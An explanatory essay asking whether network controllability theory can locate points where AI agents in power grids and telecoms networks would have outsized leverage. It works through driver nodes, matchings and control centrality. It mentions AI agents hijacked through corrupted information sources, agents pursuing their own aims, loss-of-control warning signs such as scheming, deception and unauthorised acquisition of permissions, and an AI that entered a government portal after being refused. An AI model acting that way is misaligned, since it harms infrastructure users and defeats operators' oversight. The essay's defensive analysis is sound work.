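# Can network controllability show where AI agents would have outsized leverage over infrastructure?

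## AI agents, infrastructure networks and what leverage means

Structural controllability is a branch of control theory, the mathematics of steering a system from outside. It uses a map of which components in a network influence which others to identify those from which someone could in principle steer the whole network. Researchers have applied it to financial, power and information networks. Operators of grids and data networks have begun to hand some of their work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools or control interfaces with some autonomy. If an AI agent can act at a few points in a payment system, a grid or a data network, which points would give it influence out of proportion to its access?

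Leverage here means an effect on a whole system that is large relative to the access that produces it. A security team that knew which points gave agents leverage could keep agents away from them, or guard them more closely, and be less strict elsewhere. Despite its name, structural controllability may not be able to identify those points, partly because people use "leverage" for several different things and the method deals with only one of them.

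### What agents do in infrastructure now

As of late 2026, most of the documented work that AI does on infrastructure is monitoring and advising. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) reports that agents in telecoms analyse network data, find faults and recommend actions, and that the industry eventually wants them to make and carry out decisions with no person involved. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that electric utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first.

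In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet, an executive at the telecoms operator Orange, describes a series of steps in which agents first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within defined boundaries, and eventually coordinate operations across several domains. The step from recommending to acting matters most for leverage, because the agent can then change the network directly, without needing a person to agree.

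The California ISO, which runs most of California's power grid, uses AI agents to make recommendations to the people who review equipment outages. Every day it receives more than 500 requests to take generating equipment out of service and another 200 for transmission equipment, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that agents now process more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes. They check the requests against grid models and past cases and flag anomalies before the human reviewers start their day. Other agents answer questions about operating procedures or watch critical outages and raise alerts. The reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. Khuhro works for OATI, the company that built the system with the grid operator, so this is a vendor's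 account. Latitude Media reported that operators in the earlier pilot cautiously tested four agents one at a time because AI systems can invent facts.

Deutsche Telekom has gone further, with an agent that acts on the network. Its RAN Guardian Agent (RAN stands for radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects to phones) monitors performance during big events and helps with troubleshooting. Anne Geelen's launch announcement for the company presented it as a first step towards networks that repair themselves. The agent went live in Germany in November 2025. Deutsche Telekom says that it triggered more than 100 corrective actions on its own at Christmas markets in its first month, and that managing a major event now takes around a minute instead of hours. A hundred corrections in a month is a modest number.

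In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. They compare the moment to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They think the stakes are higher this time because a failing AI-enabled control system at a utility could cut off power or water, whereas a failing AI model at a bank may cause an unnecessary fraud alert.

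Pendleton and colleagues make two observations that bear directly on leverage. First, AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications, and the operators of those services increasingly need AI. Second, as AI displaces human labour, people will have fewer chances to step in while something is going wrong or to reverse course afterwards. Pendleton and colleagues therefore want resilience measures now, before changing direction becomes prohibitively difficult.

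Their argument is about policy and is not a measurement, but others have reached the same conclusion. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, summarises five reviews from different sectors, prepared separately by organisations that share no regulator or threat model. All five found that AI adoption was ahead of governance, even at the most capable organisations. One expert Wilden interviewed said that most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. AI has also become better at attacking industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests by the security company Frenos in which three of ten models produced successful attack plans in roughly 90% of attempts.

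*SoK*, a survey from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), takes a wider view of what could go wrong. It sorts 226 research papers, government reports and industry documents under five headings: new capabilities for attackers and defenders, new ways to compromise a system, failures that spread between systems, the loss of effective human control, and strain on organisations' capacity to respond. Spreading failures come closest to leverage, because they can cascade out of proportion to the disturbance that started them.

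It is also the topic with the fewest sources in the survey, 23 against 157 for new capabilities. According to the survey, these counts reflect how much people have published, not how often incidents occur, and the gap exists because such cascades are hard to observe. So the fear that one agent at one point could disrupt a whole system rests, for now, mostly on reasoning about mechanisms.

One of those mechanisms is hard to analyse with any method that starts from a wiring diagram. When several operators rely on the same AI model, a single fault in the model can reach all of them at once, even if no cable or pipe joins them. Thapa and colleagues recommend mapping dependencies as a defence, but the analysis will miss this dependency unless the map includes the shared software.

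### Nodes, links, states and control

A heated house illustrates the basic terms. Each room is a node, a component of the network. A link is a directed influence of one node on another, such as a warm living room heating the bedroom next door. Heat also flows back, so a shared wall counts as two links, but in many networks the influence runs only one way. The state is the set of numbers that describe every node at a given moment, which in a two-room house are the two temperatures. An input is something that someone chooses to send into the network from outside, here the heat that a boiler sends to a radiator in the living room. A thermostat measures the living room's temperature and adjusts the input to reach the chosen value. If the boiler stays off, the rooms drift towards the outdoor temperature. Engineers call a node's tendency to change without outside influence its self-dynamics.

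A system is controllable if suitable inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time. Suppose a two-room house has heating and cooling equipment only in the living room, and somebody wants the living room at 16 degrees and the bedroom at 20. They can heat the living room to 28, wait until enough warmth leaks through the wall to bring the bedroom slightly above 20, then cool the living room quickly. With the right timing, the living room reaches 16 just as the bedroom falls back to 20. The same method works for any other pair of temperatures, so the house is controllable from one room.

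The definition is stronger than it sounds because it covers every possible state, including absurd ones. It is also weaker, because it requires only that the system can reach a state, not that it can stay there, and the bedroom begins to cool again a moment later. The definition also sets no limit on the input. Reaching those two temperatures within a minute would take a furnace. The size of the input needed to reach a target state, called the control effort, is a separate quantity, and a system can be controllable even if nobody could supply that effort.

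Influencing every node in a network is not enough to control it. Suppose the house has a second bedroom, identical to the first, on the other side of the living room. Whoever runs the living room's equipment can heat both bedrooms but cannot control them separately, because the living room's temperature affects both in the same way. If the bedrooms start at the same temperature, they stay equal, and any initial difference fades at a rate the equipment cannot change. The operator therefore cannot bring one bedroom to 20 and the other to 18 from equal temperatures.

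If one bedroom has a draughty window, the answer changes, because the bedrooms now respond at different speeds and a well-timed sequence of heating and cooling can bring them to different temperatures. Structural controllability ignores numerical coincidences such as perfectly identical rooms. A network is structurally controllable if it can be controlled for almost all link strengths, so an analyst can judge this from the wiring diagram without measuring anything. For this house, the verdict depends on counting each room's own heat loss as part of the diagram, a choice that greatly affects the results. The calculation identifies driver nodes, the nodes that each receive their own independent input when the network is controlled with as few inputs as possible.

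"Controllability" has a looser meaning in everyday use. When Thapa and colleagues write that AI changes the "controllability" of risk, they mean whether people can keep a danger under control. In the mathematical sense, controllability is a property of a system and its inputs, regardless of who supplies those inputs or whether anyone should supply them.

### Three things that people call leverage

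Steering a system means bringing it to a chosen state. This is demanding because it requires the right inputs at the right times and, in practice, a fairly good model of how the system responds.

Disrupting a system requires much less than controlling it, because the system only has to leave its normal working range, and it hardly matters which bad state it ends up in. In theory, controllability includes the power to disrupt, since the ability to reach any state includes the ability to reach ruinous ones. But the power to disrupt doesn't imply controllability. Somebody who can only turn off the boiler can make the whole house cold, but can't set a single room to 20 degrees. With realistic limits on inputs, even controllability may not give the power to disrupt, because a node that could steer the network with enormous inputs may not have a dramatic effect with the inputs it can actually receive.

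A third route is to influence the people who run the system. If a thermostat displays 30 degrees in a room that is at 18, the family may open the windows and let the house go cold, even though the thermostat never sent a wrong command to the boiler. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar case on a grid. An operator uses an AI assistant, which has no access to any switch, to sort incidents and plan maintenance. An adversary corrupts one of the assistant's information sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible action. The operator, tired and under time pressure, accepts the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure.

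If the California ISO's reviewers do keep the final say, any leverage the agents have comes through those reviewers. Their review is a real safeguard, but its strength depends on how carefully they check. Thapa and colleagues distinguish nominal from effective authority because operators tend to over-rely on automated advice, and a fast system can outpace the people who are supposed to approve its decisions. Deutsche Telekom's agent, by contrast, supplies inputs of its own, so it makes sense to ask what someone could steer from the points it can reach.

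Structural controllability addresses only how a network can be steered. A failure at a node it identifies may or may not spread, and a grid's wiring diagram has no link representing an operator's trust in a nightly report. One could add operators as nodes, but a person's response to advice probably doesn't behave like a link of fixed strength.

### Error, hijacking and aims of the agent's own

An agent at a powerful point in a network can do damage for different reasons. The simplest is a mistake, such as misreading an instruction, relying on stale data or inventing a fact. Clumsy mistakes disrupt a system but don't steer it, because steering takes a coordinated series of inputs. However, a capable agent that has misunderstood its target may steer the system very well towards the wrong state. For example, a heating agent that receives the instruction "68", meant in Fahrenheit, might set about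 reaching 68 degrees Celsius.

A hijacked agent pursues the aims of an outsider who has tampered with the agent or with the material it reads, as in the corrupted-source example. The outsider gains whatever access the agent has and, unlike a blundering agent, may be deliberately looking for the most powerful point.

The most contested of these cases is the agent that pursues its own aims. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. They propose seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. They report that each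 has already appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products. This is evidence that the individual signs occur, but full loss of control remains hypothetical. For infrastructure, the most relevant sign is unauthorised acquisition of resources, because it includes obtaining elevated permissions, and an agent that obtains them will not stay at the points its operator chose for it.

These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. Pearce mentions an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after its initial request was refused. That brief description could fit either persistence at a badly specified task or deliberate evasion, and the portal's operator has the same problem in both cases.

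Restricting the inputs available to an agent limits the damage it can do, whether it errs, obeys an intruder or follows its own aims, and nobody has to diagnose the cause for the restriction to work. Thapa and colleagues call the general pattern bounded deployment, in which the operator restricts an agent's authority, its connections and the reach of its possible consequences, using narrow permissions, human approval for some actions and a way to undo them. The restrictions have to hold against an agent that tries to get round them, and they do little about influence over people, since even an agent that can only write reports can mislead their readers.

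Limits also make an agent less useful. An agent that isn't allowed to change anything cannot fix a mobile network during a Christmas market. The security rule of least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its task needs, settles part of this trade-off, but two tasks may need equally narrow permissions at points that differ greatly in their importance to the network. To decide which of the two tasks should require human approval, an operator needs some way of comparing those points.

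## How structural controllability finds driver nodes

Structural controllability compares points in a network by identifying which ones would need their own input for full control of the network. It uses a simple linear model, a test of control that Rudolf Kalman published in 1963, and a 1974 theorem that makes the test usable when nobody has measured the links.

### The linear model and Kalman's test

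The model is a single equation:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is the state, a list of N numbers, one for each node, and dx/dt is the rate at which each number changes. A is an N × N table of link strengths. Its entry a₂₁, in row 2 and column 1, is the strength of the link from node 1 to node 2, so the first subscript is the node being influenced. A positive entry means node 1 pushes node 2 up, a negative entry means it pushes node 2 down, and zero means there is no link. The diagonal entries, such as a₂₂, describe self-dynamics, the effect of each node's state on its own rate of change. The list u contains the M input signals, which someone outside the network chooses and can vary over time. B is an N × M table that gives the strength with which each signal enters each node.

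In the linear model, each node changes at a rate equal to the weighted sum of the nodes that link to it, plus any signals that enter it directly. Few real systems behave exactly this way. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011), which brought the method to large networks, starts with the linear model because the controllability of nonlinear systems resembles that of linear ones in many respects. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) gives the example of balancing a stick on a palm. The true equation of motion is nonlinear, but a linear one approximates it well while the stick is nearly upright. The linear version is controllable, which is consistent with people's ability to balance a stick in practice.

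Kalman's test works by collecting the directions in which an input can push the state. A signal first changes the nodes that it enters, and B contains those directions. These nodes pass the change along their links, which gives the directions in AB. Another round of links gives A²B, and so on. Whatever signals somebody sends, a system that starts from zero can only reach states that are weighted sums of these directions. Powers of A from the Nth upwards add nothing new, so it is enough to put the first N blocks side by side:

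C = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B]

The rank of this matrix is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is N, the inputs can move the state in all N dimensions and the system is controllable. If the rank is lower, the inputs cannot produce some combinations of node values.

Consider a chain of three nodes, 1→2→3, with one input at node 1 and no self-dynamics. The signal enters node 1 with strength b₁, and the three columns are:

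- B = (b₁, 0, 0)
- AB = (0, a₂₁b₁, 0)
- A²B = (0, 0, a₃₂a₂₁b₁)

Each column has its only nonzero entry in a different row, so the rank is 3 and the chain is controllable from node 1. The strengths don't matter as long as none is zero. One signal can set all three values because node 2 accumulates the past values of node 1, and node 3 accumulates those of node 2. A well-chosen sequence of ups and downs in the signal can therefore bring all three to their targets at the same moment. An input at node 3 alone would give rank 1, because no link leads back up the chain.

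A star with the links 1→2 and 1→3, and again one input at node 1, gives a different answer:

- B = (b₁, 0, 0)
- AB = (0, a₂₁b₁, a₃₁b₁)
- A²B = (0, 0, 0)

The rank is only 2 because both outer nodes receive the same history from node 1, so they always move in a fixed proportion. If a₂₁ is 1 and a₃₁ is 2, and everything starts at zero, node 3 will always have twice the value of node 2, whatever the signal at node 1. The identical bedrooms in the heated house had the same problem. Peruzzo, Baggio and Ticozzi (2025) note in *Obtaining Structural Network Controllability with Higher-Order Local Dynamics* that giving every node the same self-dynamics would not change the rank.

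A second, independent signal makes the star controllable. Attaching it to node 2 with strength b₂ adds the column (0, b₂, 0), which raises the rank to 3. Attaching it to node 3 would work equally well.

Kalman's test is easy to apply to three nodes but very hard to apply to a large network. It requires the strength of every link, which people don't know for most real networks. They may have only a rough estimate, or the strength may change from hour to hour, as internet traffic does.

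Better measurements would solve only part of the problem. In a network of 1,000 nodes, the last block of the matrix contains the 999th power of A, and a link strength of 0.5 raised to that power has 300 zeros after the decimal point. Because of rounding errors, a computer can't reliably tell whether a column of such small numbers is independent of the others.

The test also covers only one set of input nodes at a time. To find the smallest sufficient set by trial and error, an analyst would have to test up to 2ᴺ − 1 combinations, which is more than a thousand trillion for 50 nodes. According to Liu and colleagues, these obstacles had limited earlier work to networks of a few dozen nodes.

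### Lin's test of the wiring diagram

Finding out whether two components interact is usually much easier than finding out how strongly. In *Structural controllability*, Lin (1974) showed that knowing which components interact is often enough to tell whether a system is controllable. He treats every entry of A and B as either a fixed zero, where there is no link, or a number that can take any value independently of the others. The system is structurally controllable if at least one choice of these numbers passes Kalman's test.

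If one choice of link strengths makes a system controllable, almost every choice does. A structurally controllable system fails Kalman's test only if certain sums of products of link strengths equal exactly zero, and strengths picked at random from a continuous range have zero probability of meeting that condition. Ramos, Aguiar and Pequito (2020) point out in *Structural Systems Theory* that if the wiring diagram fails the structural test, no choice of strengths makes the system controllable. For example, the star with one input stays uncontrollable however its two links are adjusted.

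A third small network shows what a fluke looks like. Take the star and add links in both directions between its outer nodes, so that the links are 1→2, 1→3, 2→3 and 3→2. With one input at node 1, the columns are:

- B = (b₁, 0, 0)
- AB = (0, a₂₁b₁, a₃₁b₁)
- A²B = (0, a₂₃a₃₁b₁, a₃₂a₂₁b₁)

Liu and Barabási show that the rank is 3 unless a₃₂a₂₁² happens to equal a₂₃a₃₁². If all four links have strength 1, the two products are equal and the system is not controllable. Changing the strength of one of the links between the outer nodes to 1.01 makes the system controllable, but only barely.

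That equality would be a remarkable coincidence in a cell or a food web, but it might not be in an engineered network, because engineers often install identical components. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparsity in control problems* that repeated link strengths and symmetries can make such a system uncontrollable even when its wiring diagram suggests it is controllable. They also note that an adversary who can alter link strengths could exploit this.

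A stricter property, strong structural controllability, closes this gap by requiring control for every nonzero choice of strengths. A colouring game decides whether a network has it. Nodes that receive inputs start black and the rest start white. Whenever a black node links to exactly one white node, that white node turns black. If the whole network ends up black, control holds for all strengths. The chain passes with an input at node 1. The third network gets stuck at once because node 1 links to two white nodes, so it needs a second input at node 2 or 3 to pass.

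So that network needs one input for almost all strengths and two for all of them. Ballotta and colleagues describe the two counts as lower and upper bounds on the number of inputs. No known method can quickly find the smallest set of inputs that works for all strengths in every network, so most research on large networks uses the "almost all" version.

By Lin's theorem, a system is structurally controllable if and only if its wiring diagram has no inaccessible nodes and no dilations. An inaccessible node is one that no path from any input reaches. A dilation is a group of nodes that receives links from fewer nodes and inputs than the group has members. In the star with one input, the two outer nodes form a dilation because they receive links only from node 1, so their values can't vary separately.

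Lin also described the shape that a controllable network must contain, which he called a cactus. Its stem is a path that begins at an input. It may also have buds, which are closed loops, each reached from the rest of the cactus by a link. In the third network, the input and node 1 can form the stem, and the loop between nodes 2 and 3 can be a bud. Lin considered only one input, but Shields and Pearson extended the theorem to several in 1976.

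Because structural controllability ignores the numbers, it gives only a yes or a no. As Ramos and colleagues acknowledge, the wiring diagram alone can't determine how much effort control takes, so a network that is barely controllable gets the same yes as one that is easy to steer.

### Counting driver nodes with a matching

Checking for faults shows whether a given set of inputs is sufficient, but it doesn't find the set. Liu and colleagues proved that the smallest number of inputs needed can be calculated from a maximum matching, which is a set of as many links as possible where no two start at the same node or end at the same node.

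The method splits every node into two copies, a sender and a receiver. A link from node 1 to node 2 becomes a line from sender 1 to receiver 2. The method then pairs as many senders with receivers as possible, following only existing lines and using each copy at most once. Liu and Barabási compare this to filling vacancies when each applicant wants only some of the jobs and can take only one, and each job can go to only one applicant. An algorithm that Hopcroft and Karp published in 1973 solves this problem efficiently.

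Once the pairing is complete, translate the pairs back into links. A node is matched if one of these links points at it. Every unmatched node needs a signal of its own, so the smallest number of inputs is

N_D = max(N − matching size, 1)

In the star, sender 1 has lines to receivers 2 and 3 but can pair with only one of them. The matching has size 1, so N_D is 3 − 1 = 2, which agrees with Kalman's test. The unmatched nodes are 1 and 3 if the matching uses the link 1→2, or 1 and 2 if it uses 1→3. The formula gives the number of driver nodes but often does not determine which nodes they are. The table gives one maximum matching for each of four small networks.

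| Network | A maximum matching | Unmatched nodes | N_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: 1→2→3 | 1→2, 2→3 | 1 | 1 |
| Star: 1→2, 1→3 | 1→2 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| Reversed star: 2→1, 3→1 | 2→1 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| Ring: 1→2→3→1 | all three links | none | 1 |

The formula works because the links in a matching form separate paths and closed loops. Each path needs its own signal at its first node, the unmatched one, and the signal travels down the path as it does in the chain. A loop doesn't need a separate signal because, for almost all link strengths, it responds with its own timing, so a signal it shares with a path can still steer it separately. If the matching consists only of loops, as in the ring, no node is unmatched, but the network still needs a signal to drive it, so the formula never gives less than 1.

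An ordinary computer can do the calculation quickly, because the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of links times the square root of the number of nodes. For the largest network in the 2011 study, a map of 325,729 web pages with about 1.5 million links, that product is somewhat under a billion. The number of combinations to test by trial and error would have nearly 100,000 digits.

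Researchers still use the formula in the same form. For example, *High-order Knowledge Based Network Controllability Robustness Prediction* (2026) uses it to track how many driver nodes a directed network needs as its nodes fail.

### One signal can enter several nodes

N_D counts the independent signals needed to control a network. The number of nodes somebody must access to deliver those signals can be much larger. *Minimum Input Selection for Structural Controllability* (Olshevsky, 2014) gives an extreme example. Suppose that a network has three nodes, though any number would work, with no links between them, and that each node decays at a different rate. One signal can control all three because they respond to it at different speeds, so N_D is 1. But the signal has to enter every node directly because no node can pass it on.

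Liu and Barabási call every node that receives a signal an actuator node and use "driver node" only for actuator nodes that don't share a signal. In one five-node example, two signals are enough to control the network, but three nodes have to receive one.

A low N_D doesn't mean that there are only a few places to guard, because N_D counts independent signals, and one signal may have to be supplied at many nodes. An agent with a single account that sends the same command to a hundred devices can supply one signal at a hundred nodes, while an agent with full command of one device can supply it at only one. A network with an N_D of 1 might be controllable by the first agent but not by the second.

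Finding the fewest nodes that need to receive a signal is a separate problem. If the link strengths are fixed and known, no fast exact method exists. For structural controllability, Olshevsky showed that a computer can solve the problem about as quickly as it can find a maximum matching. His algorithm also accepts a list of nodes that no input may touch, and either finds the smallest permitted set or reports that there is none. This would be more useful than N_D to an operator deciding on permissions, though it still concerns full control rather than damage.

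### Results from 37 real networks

Liu and colleagues applied their method to 37 networks of 12 types: gene regulation, trust between people, food webs, a power grid, metabolism, electronic circuits, the nervous system of a worm, citations between papers, the web, the internet, social communication, and contacts within organisations. The driver fraction, N_D divided by the number of nodes, ranged from 0.013 to 0.965. A network of 77 people in a manufacturing organisation had the lowest fraction, with one driver node. A yeast gene network had the highest, and nearly all of its 4,441 nodes would need their own signal.

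The gene networks needed independent signals at around 80% of their nodes or more, while several of the social networks needed very few. The researchers had expected something like the opposite. Gene networks exist to control a cell, so one might expect evolution to have made them easy to steer, whereas people don't readily let others steer them.

I would be reluctant to conclude much about people from this.

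The 77 people in the manufacturing organisation have 2,228 links between them, an average of 29 outgoing links each, so a matching can easily cover everyone. The low driver-node count reflects this density and doesn't mean that one employee could run the organisation. Driver fractions also vary widely across the social networks. Among the trust networks, the fraction is 0.045 for users of the website Slashdot and 0.666 for voters in Wikipedia elections.

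To find out what determines N_D, Liu and colleagues randomly rewired each network in two ways. When they kept only the total numbers of nodes and links, N_D usually no longer matched the original. In the yeast network, the fraction of driver nodes fell from 0.965 to 0.083. When they also kept each node's numbers of incoming and outgoing links, the yeast fraction stayed at 0.965. They concluded that N_D depends mainly on the degree distribution (how many nodes have each number of links) and hardly at all on which nodes those links join.

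That conclusion holds for most, but not all, of the 37 networks. The same rewiring raised the Slashdot figure from 0.045 to 0.278 and lowered one food web's figure from 0.541 to 0.200. Liu and colleagues plotted the counts on a logarithmic scale covering several orders of magnitude, so a sixfold difference looks small on the plot even though it is large for somebody studying a single network.

In a large random network with many links, the driver fraction shrinks roughly as e^(−k/2), where k is the average number of links per node, incoming and outgoing together. Raising k by 2 therefore cuts the fraction by nearly two thirds. Networks with hubs, nodes that have many more links than most others, need more driver nodes at the same average. For example, a star with one centre and N − 1 outer nodes has a matching of size 1, so it needs N − 1 signals. Sparse and uneven networks need the most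 independent signals for their size, and many real networks are both. The number of signals does not measure control effort.

Liu and colleagues call a link critical if losing it raises N_D. Both links in the chain are critical, because cutting either one leaves two separate pieces that each need a signal. Neither link in the star is critical, because N_D stays at 2 if either one is lost. Most of the real networks had few critical links or none, so losing a single link would rarely change the number of signals required.

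Their best-known finding is that driver nodes tend to avoid hubs. They divided the nodes of two kinds of model network into three equal groups by number of links, and driver nodes were significantly more common in the group with the fewest links than in the group with the most. In the real networks, the average driver node had fewer links than the average node or about as many. This was unexpected because hubs strongly affect how disease spreads and whether a network stays connected when nodes fail.

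The matching helps explain this. A node is a driver when no link in the matching points at it, and a node with many incoming links has many chances to be matched. Outgoing links don't add any chances, so the direction of a node's links matters more than their total number. The centre of the star is always a driver node, because nothing links to it. If both arrows pointed at the centre instead, it would never be a driver node, although it would have the same number of links.

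Later work supports this reading. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2013), in *Structural controllability of complex networks based on preferential matching*, chose among the possible maximum matchings and found driver sets of the smallest possible size made up of nodes with many or a moderate number of links. Even under the earlier method, driver nodes in some networks had more links than average, and whether they did was closely related to the direction of the links. *Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Hypergraphs* (2026) extends the analysis to networks in which one link can join more than two nodes. In its simulated networks with hubs, driver nodes tended to have fewer incoming links than average, but in clustered and small-world networks they were about average or slightly better connected.

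"Driver nodes avoid hubs" is therefore not a rule about where influence lies. Many nodes are drivers only because nothing else in the network can steer them independently. Node 3 in the star, for example, has no outgoing links, yet it belongs to one of the two smallest driver sets.

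## Why a driver node is not always a powerful one

Whether a node is on a list of drivers depends on what can steer it, so the list doesn't rank nodes by what they can steer.

Liu and Barabási describe three ways a node can become a driver, following a scheme Ruths and Ruths published in 2014. First, only an outside signal can steer a starting point (a node without incoming links). Second, some networks have more end points (nodes without outgoing links) than starting points. Each starting point can steer only one end point independently, so every surplus end point needs another signal. Third, a path may branch in the middle of the network, and the extra branches need their own signals.

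Most driver nodes in gene-regulation networks come from surplus end points. The yeast network's high driver count therefore probably reflects thousands of genes that regulate no others, rather than thousands of powerful ones. *Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Hypergraphs* suggests that weak influence could be useful in networks dominated by hubs, because acting on peripheral driver nodes may reduce unintended effects on the rest of the network.

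### Many equally small sets

The method doesn't favour either of the star's two smallest driver sets, and in larger networks such choices multiply. A network of 40 separate copies of the star has 120 nodes and 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) smallest driver sets, because each copy independently offers two options.

Real networks reach similar numbers. In *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, Jiang and Lai (2019) analysed maps of which pollinators visit which plants. One network has 84 species joined by 145 links, and about 10¹² smallest driver sets. Inspecting them all at one per second would take more than 30,000 years. They counted the sets using exact controllability, a variant of the method that takes the link strengths as given, so it can handle influence that runs equally in both directions.

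A single run of a matching algorithm returns only one of these sets, and which one it returns can depend on the order of the nodes in the input file. Two analysts could get different sets from the same map without either making a mistake.

### Sorting nodes by how often they appear

One remedy is to consider all the smallest driver sets together. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Emergence of Bimodality in Controlling Complex Networks*, call a node critical if it belongs to all of them, intermittent if it belongs to only some, and redundant if it belongs to none. In the star, node 1 is critical and the outer nodes are intermittent. In the chain, node 1 is critical and the other two nodes are redundant.

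Finding the critical nodes doesn't require listing a trillion sets, because Jia and colleagues proved that a node is critical exactly when it has no incoming links. Such a node is always a driver, like the centre of the star. To see why a node with an incoming link isn't critical, suppose that node 3 has a link from node 1 but is unmatched. The matching must already use another link from node 1, since otherwise adding 1→3 would make it larger. Replacing that other link with 1→3 gives a matching of the same size in which node 3 is matched, so at least one smallest driver set leaves out node 3.

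To find the redundant nodes, the algorithm temporarily removes each matched node and checks whether the sender paired with it can get a new partner, if necessary by rearranging other pairs. If the sender can't, the node is redundant.

Under this sorting, either most nodes in a dense network are redundant, which Jia and colleagues call centralised control, or more than 90% can belong to some smallest set of drivers, which they call distributed control. Networks with identical distributions of incoming and outgoing links can fall into either group. Reversing a single well-chosen link was enough to switch the manufacturing organisation from the 2011 study between the groups, so an analyst who recorded that link backwards could misclassify much of the organisation.

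Jia and colleagues conclude from this that, in a centralised network, it is enough to protect the small fraction of nodes that can be drivers. That may prevent full control, but it still allows partial control. If somebody guards only node 1 of the chain, an intruder at node 2 can still steer nodes 2 and 3, even though both are redundant.

A node's control capacity is a finer measure: the share of smallest driver sets that include the node. Each outer node of the star has a control capacity of one half. Researchers estimate control capacity in larger networks by sampling, and Jiang and Lai used 1,000 random sets per network. In one of their networks, nearly every species appeared about equally often, so control capacity was of little use for ranking them.

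Even where control capacity does distinguish between nodes, it doesn't measure their influence. Li and Liu (2020), in *Controlling network dynamics*, report that a node's control capacity falls as it gains incoming links and doesn't depend on its number of outgoing links, although a node can influence others only through its outgoing links.

Another approach is to delete a node and recalculate N_D. Deleting node 2 of the chain raises N_D from 1 to 2, because the two remaining nodes are no longer connected. Liu and Barabási cite a study of human proteins in which the nodes whose deletion raised N_D tended to be disease genes, or targets of viruses or approved drugs. That is some evidence that the calculation can identify nodes of practical importance. But it misses the centre of the star, whose deletion leaves N_D at 2 even though the outer nodes lose the only node that influenced them.

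### Control centrality

*Control Centrality and Hierarchical Structure in Complex Networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2012) defines a node's control centrality as the number of independent dimensions of the network's state that the node can steer by itself. This number is the rank that Kalman's matrix has for almost all link strengths when one signal is attached to that node and none to any other.

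For the chain 1→2→3, the signal at node 1 gives rank 3, as before. With the signal at node 2 instead, the columns are:

- B = (0, b₂, 0)
- AB = (0, 0, a₃₂b₂)
- A²B = (0, 0, 0)

The rank is 2, so node 2 has a control centrality of 2. Node 3 can steer only itself, so its control centrality is 1. Node 2 never appears in a smallest driver set, but it can steer more of its network than an outer node of the star can, and that outer node appears in half of the star's smallest driver sets.

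For large networks, a theorem by Hosoe lets us calculate a node's control centrality from the wiring diagram. As in Lin's cactus, the building blocks are a path that starts at the signal and closed loops that the signal can reach. Control centrality is the largest number of nodes these can cover without overlapping. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds this number efficiently.

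In the star, the path can cover the centre and one outer node, which gives the centre a control centrality of 2. It would still be 2 with a million outer nodes, as long as the outer nodes have no self-dynamics or all have the same self-dynamics. The number of nodes a node can reach is therefore a poor guide to its control centrality, and Liu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two in real networks.

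One study calculated control centrality for every node in four networks. In a manufacturing organisation, a large share of the 77 people could each control the whole network. In a network of 7,253 US corporations linked by ownership, most nodes had low control centrality, and even the highest-scoring node could control only about 1% of the dimensions of the network's state. The networks of political blogs and university emails each had a few powerful nodes and many weak ones.

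The result for the manufacturing organisation again reflects its density, and doesn't mean that dozens of people could each run the organisation. When nearly every node has the maximum value, the measure also gives no reason to treat some nodes more strictly than others.

Liu and colleagues then rewired the networks at random. As long as each node kept its numbers of incoming and outgoing links, the overall distribution of control centrality hardly changed, but a node's value in the real network did not predict its value in the rewired one. Link counts can therefore show roughly how unequally control centrality is distributed in a network, but identifying the nodes with high values requires knowing the actual wiring.

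Liu and colleagues proved that in a network without closed loops, a node's control centrality equals its layer number in the hierarchy. Layer 1 contains the nodes with no outgoing links. Layer 2 contains the nodes that have no outgoing links once layer 1 is removed, and so on until every node has a layer. The chain has three layers, so its nodes have control centralities of 3, 2 and 1 from top to bottom.

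A node's layer number is the number of nodes on the longest path that starts from it. A node at the top of a ten-step chain of command therefore has a higher control centrality than one that directly instructs a thousand others. This ranking fits a definition based on independent steering, but the second node would be more worrying for many kinds of harm.

Most real networks contain loops. An analyst can still assign layers by first merging each group of nodes that can all reach one another into a single node. A node's layer number is then a lower bound on its control centrality and is much quicker to calculate than the exact value.

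### Control contribution

Control centrality describes a node acting alone. When several driver nodes work together, each takes charge of a separate part of the network. The largest part that a node steers in any smallest driver set, as a fraction of the network, is its control range. Zhang, Garas and Schweitzer (2019), in *Control contribution identifies top driver nodes in complex networks*, multiply this by control capacity:

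control contribution = control capacity × control range

Their simplest example is a three-node network with an isolated node 1 and a link 2→3. Nodes 1 and 2 both have a control capacity of 1 because both belong to the only smallest driver set. But node 1 steers a third of the network and node 2 steers two thirds. The new measure, control contribution, corrects this fault in control capacity by scoring them 1/3 and 2/3. The table compares the measures for this network, the chain and the star.

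| Network | Node | Control capacity | Control centrality | Control contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
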